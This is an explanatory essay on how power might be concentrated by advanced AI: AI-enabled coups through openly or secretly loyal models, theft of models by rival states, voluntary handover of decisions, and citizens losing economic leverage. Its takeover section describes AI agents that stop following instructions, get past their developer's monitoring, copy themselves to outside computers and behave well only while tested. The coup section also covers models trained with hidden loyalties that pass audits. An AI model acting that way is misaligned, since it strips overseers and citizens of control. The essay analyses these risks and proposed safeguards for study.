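Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways it could happen:

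- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them covertly. The model passes its safety tests, the army installs it in robots or command systems, and it later helps with a coup. It might also pass the loyalty on to models that it helps to build.
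- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials are the only people who can use AI with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. They use it to gain power until they can take over.

The more people a plot involves, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of ten people then has about a 90% chance of staying secret, while a plot of a thousand has about a 0.004% chance. Real plotters choose people they trust, so a large group's odds are better than this, but replacing 990 people with obedient AI would still greatly improve the odds of secrecy.

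Davidson and his co-authors want companies to set rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and give several outside groups access to their best systems. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If each supplier's model had a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty, and models from three suppliers had to approve an order, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.1%. The calculation holds only if the models are independent, and a loyalty hidden in one could spread if competitors trained their own models on its answers.

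One objection is that armed forces adopt AI slowly, as former officials interviewed for OpenAI's report on international security emphasized. A country whose army is still human can resist a president with loyal robots. This makes open loyalty the least urgent route, but exclusive access could begin inside a company years before the army adopted AI. Another objection is that the plotters would need an AI that reliably obeyed them. If nobody knew how to build one, they might put the AI in power instead of themselves.

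The safeguards also have drawbacks. Giving more people access to a powerful hacking system makes theft and misuse easier. An audit may miss a loyalty designed to survive audits. And an AI that refuses to help with a coup has to judge which orders are illegal, so whoever trains it gains influence over what an army can do. That is close to what the Pentagon objected to. "All lawful uses" doesn't include a coup, but a leader attempting one would insist that the orders were lawful.

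This argument is mostly theoretical for now, since no one has carried out such a coup, but it is a strong reason to set rules early. A company's executives have little reason to resist limits on their own access while they have no plan to abuse it, but someone who already had such a plan would fight the limits.

### A rival state with a stolen model

A foreign government might be able to steal superintelligence instead of building it. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo has spoken to security staff at AI companies who assume that the Chinese Communist Party has already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano estimates fixing the companies' security would take months at least, and possibly six to 12.

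A state that stole an AI company's model would already have an army, a legal system and perhaps plenty of chips, unlike an AI company working alone. But it would have to keep improving the model without the people who made it, and it would also copy any hidden flaw or secret loyalty in the model. Theft is therefore more likely to leave two powers with similar AI than to put the thief in sole control, unless the thief has more computing power or is willing to act sooner.

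### The AI itself

All of these human holders depend on an AI that does what they mean, a property researchers call alignment. Christiano thinks they may not get one. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". In that situation, a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying that many people would probably die, and that even if they did not, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination.

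*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which an AI company automates its research, and a large group of its AI agents stops following instructions and gains effective control of the company. The agents copy themselves to outside computers. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet and, finally, overthrow the government.

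To hold power themselves, AI agents would need goals that conflict with their developer's and a way to get past its monitoring. They would also need computers that nobody could switch off, and people or robots to keep the power stations and chip factories running. An AI that could persuade, pay or threaten people might not need its own robots at first.

Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions. He called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) describes the condition for the three-year estimate as AI companies failing to take proactive steps.

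A constant 10% annual risk would add up to only about 27% over three years, and reaching 50% would take about 21% a year. The 10% and 50% estimates are compatible if the first allows for some chance that developers slow down and the second does not. Christiano also expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

The yearly estimate depends heavily on his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and he puts the chance of a takeover at full speed above 10%, he must think superintelligence arriving that soon would lead to a takeover that year more than 30% of the time. He thinks no existing method on its own has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The companies hope AI will find a better one during the intelligence explosion.

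The simplest reply is that he expects superintelligence too soon. Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of superintelligence before 2029, which is equivalent to about 27% over three years if the yearly chance is constant. Someone who accepts that forecast can't put the chance of a takeover by superintelligence within those three years at 50%, even if every superintelligence would attempt one and succeed.

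Narayanan and Kapoor raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, before Christiano's lectures. They argue that people won't give an AI control over anything important until it has proved reliable at less important work, so a system that badly misunderstood its goals would fail early and do little damage. This is a good answer for hospitals and banks, but it is weaker against Christiano's scenario, because AI companies are already letting AI do a growing share of their research and the AI he describes takes control without permission. An AI that knew people were testing it might also behave well until it no longer had to. Even so, METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's July models gives some reassurance about present systems.

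Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic than Christiano. In *The Problem*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't depend on any recent model, though his short timelines do.

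Christiano's 10% is a personal judgment. He has published no calculation for it, and there are no past takeovers to check it against. He gave it as a private citizen, although he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. The three-year estimate depends less on exactly when superintelligence arrives than the one-year estimate does, but both rely on the claim that current methods would often fail to control it.

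### Giving decisions away

People could also give AI power voluntarily. Axios reported on November 25, 2026, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

Leaders of competing companies disagreed, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover", and Sam Altman argued that people should stay in charge. Five days after the Axios report, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in their proposal for limits on superintelligence that they would rather never build it than surrender human control.

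Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering human free will, and that he wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The leaders all say publicly that people should stay in charge, while selling AI that takes over decisions people used to make. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car, but less clear for a government that automates one task after another. A minister who had to approve a thousand AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each, and so would have formal authority but little chance to use it.

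Whether people can reverse a decision is a better test of control than whether someone approved it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can go back to timers within a day, but a country that lets AI run its army can't take back command if it no longer has officers who know how to lead one. Competition makes this kind of dependence more likely, because a company or army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

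### Sharing power among many

Power could be widely shared if several developers reached superintelligence at about the same time, which is realistic given how close together the leading American companies are. Each could offer customers and governments an alternative to the others and help detect a rival's attempt to seize power. But even a short lead could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. And if five companies share the power equally, their five chief executives may still have far more of it than everyone else.

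Open-weight models spread power further, since anyone with enough chips can run them and no company can withdraw them. But they spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to compete with the leading developer, which has more chips and can run more copies. They also let criminals and terrorists remove whatever restrictions the developer trained in. If a system could help someone build a biological weapon, that risk might outweigh the benefit of spreading power.

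Public ownership would give citizens a legal claim on the company itself. A public fund could, for example, hold a majority of the voting shares and appoint the directors. But whoever controls the fund controls the AI, so letting a single ministry vote all the shares would concentrate power. Splitting the votes among several elected bodies would reduce that risk but slow decisions.

Benefit-sharing distributes money without changing who has control. Suppose a company makes $10 trillion a year in profit and gives a fifth of it to the world's eight billion people. Each person would get $250 a year. If profits grew tenfold, each would get $2,500, which would change many lives in poor countries. But the company would still have $80 trillion a year to spend as it liked, and recipients might have no way to make it keep paying.

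Several independent holders of power, each with some control over the others, would protect people better than one generous holder, but only if they agreed on the arrangement early and someone could enforce it.

### When nobody needs citizens' work

Citizens could lose power even if no single company, leader or AI takes control. Carvalho argues that financial capital, skilled people and ordinary labor have depended on one another throughout history. Factory owners needed workers, and states needed soldiers and taxpayers. After industrialization caused upheaval and the threat of revolution, advanced economies built welfare states with pensions, schools and health care.

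If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population. A general strike can stop most of the economy when people produce 90% of its output, but if they produced only 5%, a strike would do little harm to the owners of the machines. If the army were automated too, the owners would also have less reason to fear a revolt. Carvalho concludes that elites would have no incentive to support public education or a universal basic income, and might try to undo earlier reforms.

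He adds that AI companies could in effect go on strike against a country by cutting off its access to essential systems. This power depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, so competition would limit it. But citizens could still lose their bargaining power, because ten competing AI companies could make human labor unnecessary just as thoroughly as one.

Carvalho also worries that people would learn less if they expected machines to outperform them, which would speed up their replacement. He presents all this as unlikely but catastrophic.

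The weak point of the argument is the step from losing economic leverage to losing political rights. Norway has remained a democracy even though it earns a great deal from oil, an industry that employs few people for the money it brings in. Laws, habits and beliefs about fairness can protect people whose work nobody needs, as they already protect many retired or disabled people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its police and soldiers are still citizens, a protection that a country with automated police would have lost.

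Carvalho's remedies are meant to keep power divided while citizens still have some. He wants competition policy to limit how much of the economy anyone can control, even where consumers get low prices. He proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials at random from the population, which would make it harder for a rich company to decide who holds office. He also wants advanced countries outside the United States to build their own AI, so that no foreign supplier can cut them off.

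The last of these could speed up the race to superintelligence by adding competitors. Random selection would give ordinary people seats in a legislature, but those seats would give them little power if the legislature can't control the AI. Competition policy is the most practical place to start, because governments already have agencies that can block mergers and break up companies. Those agencies would have to act before the companies became too important to the state for any official to risk weakening them.
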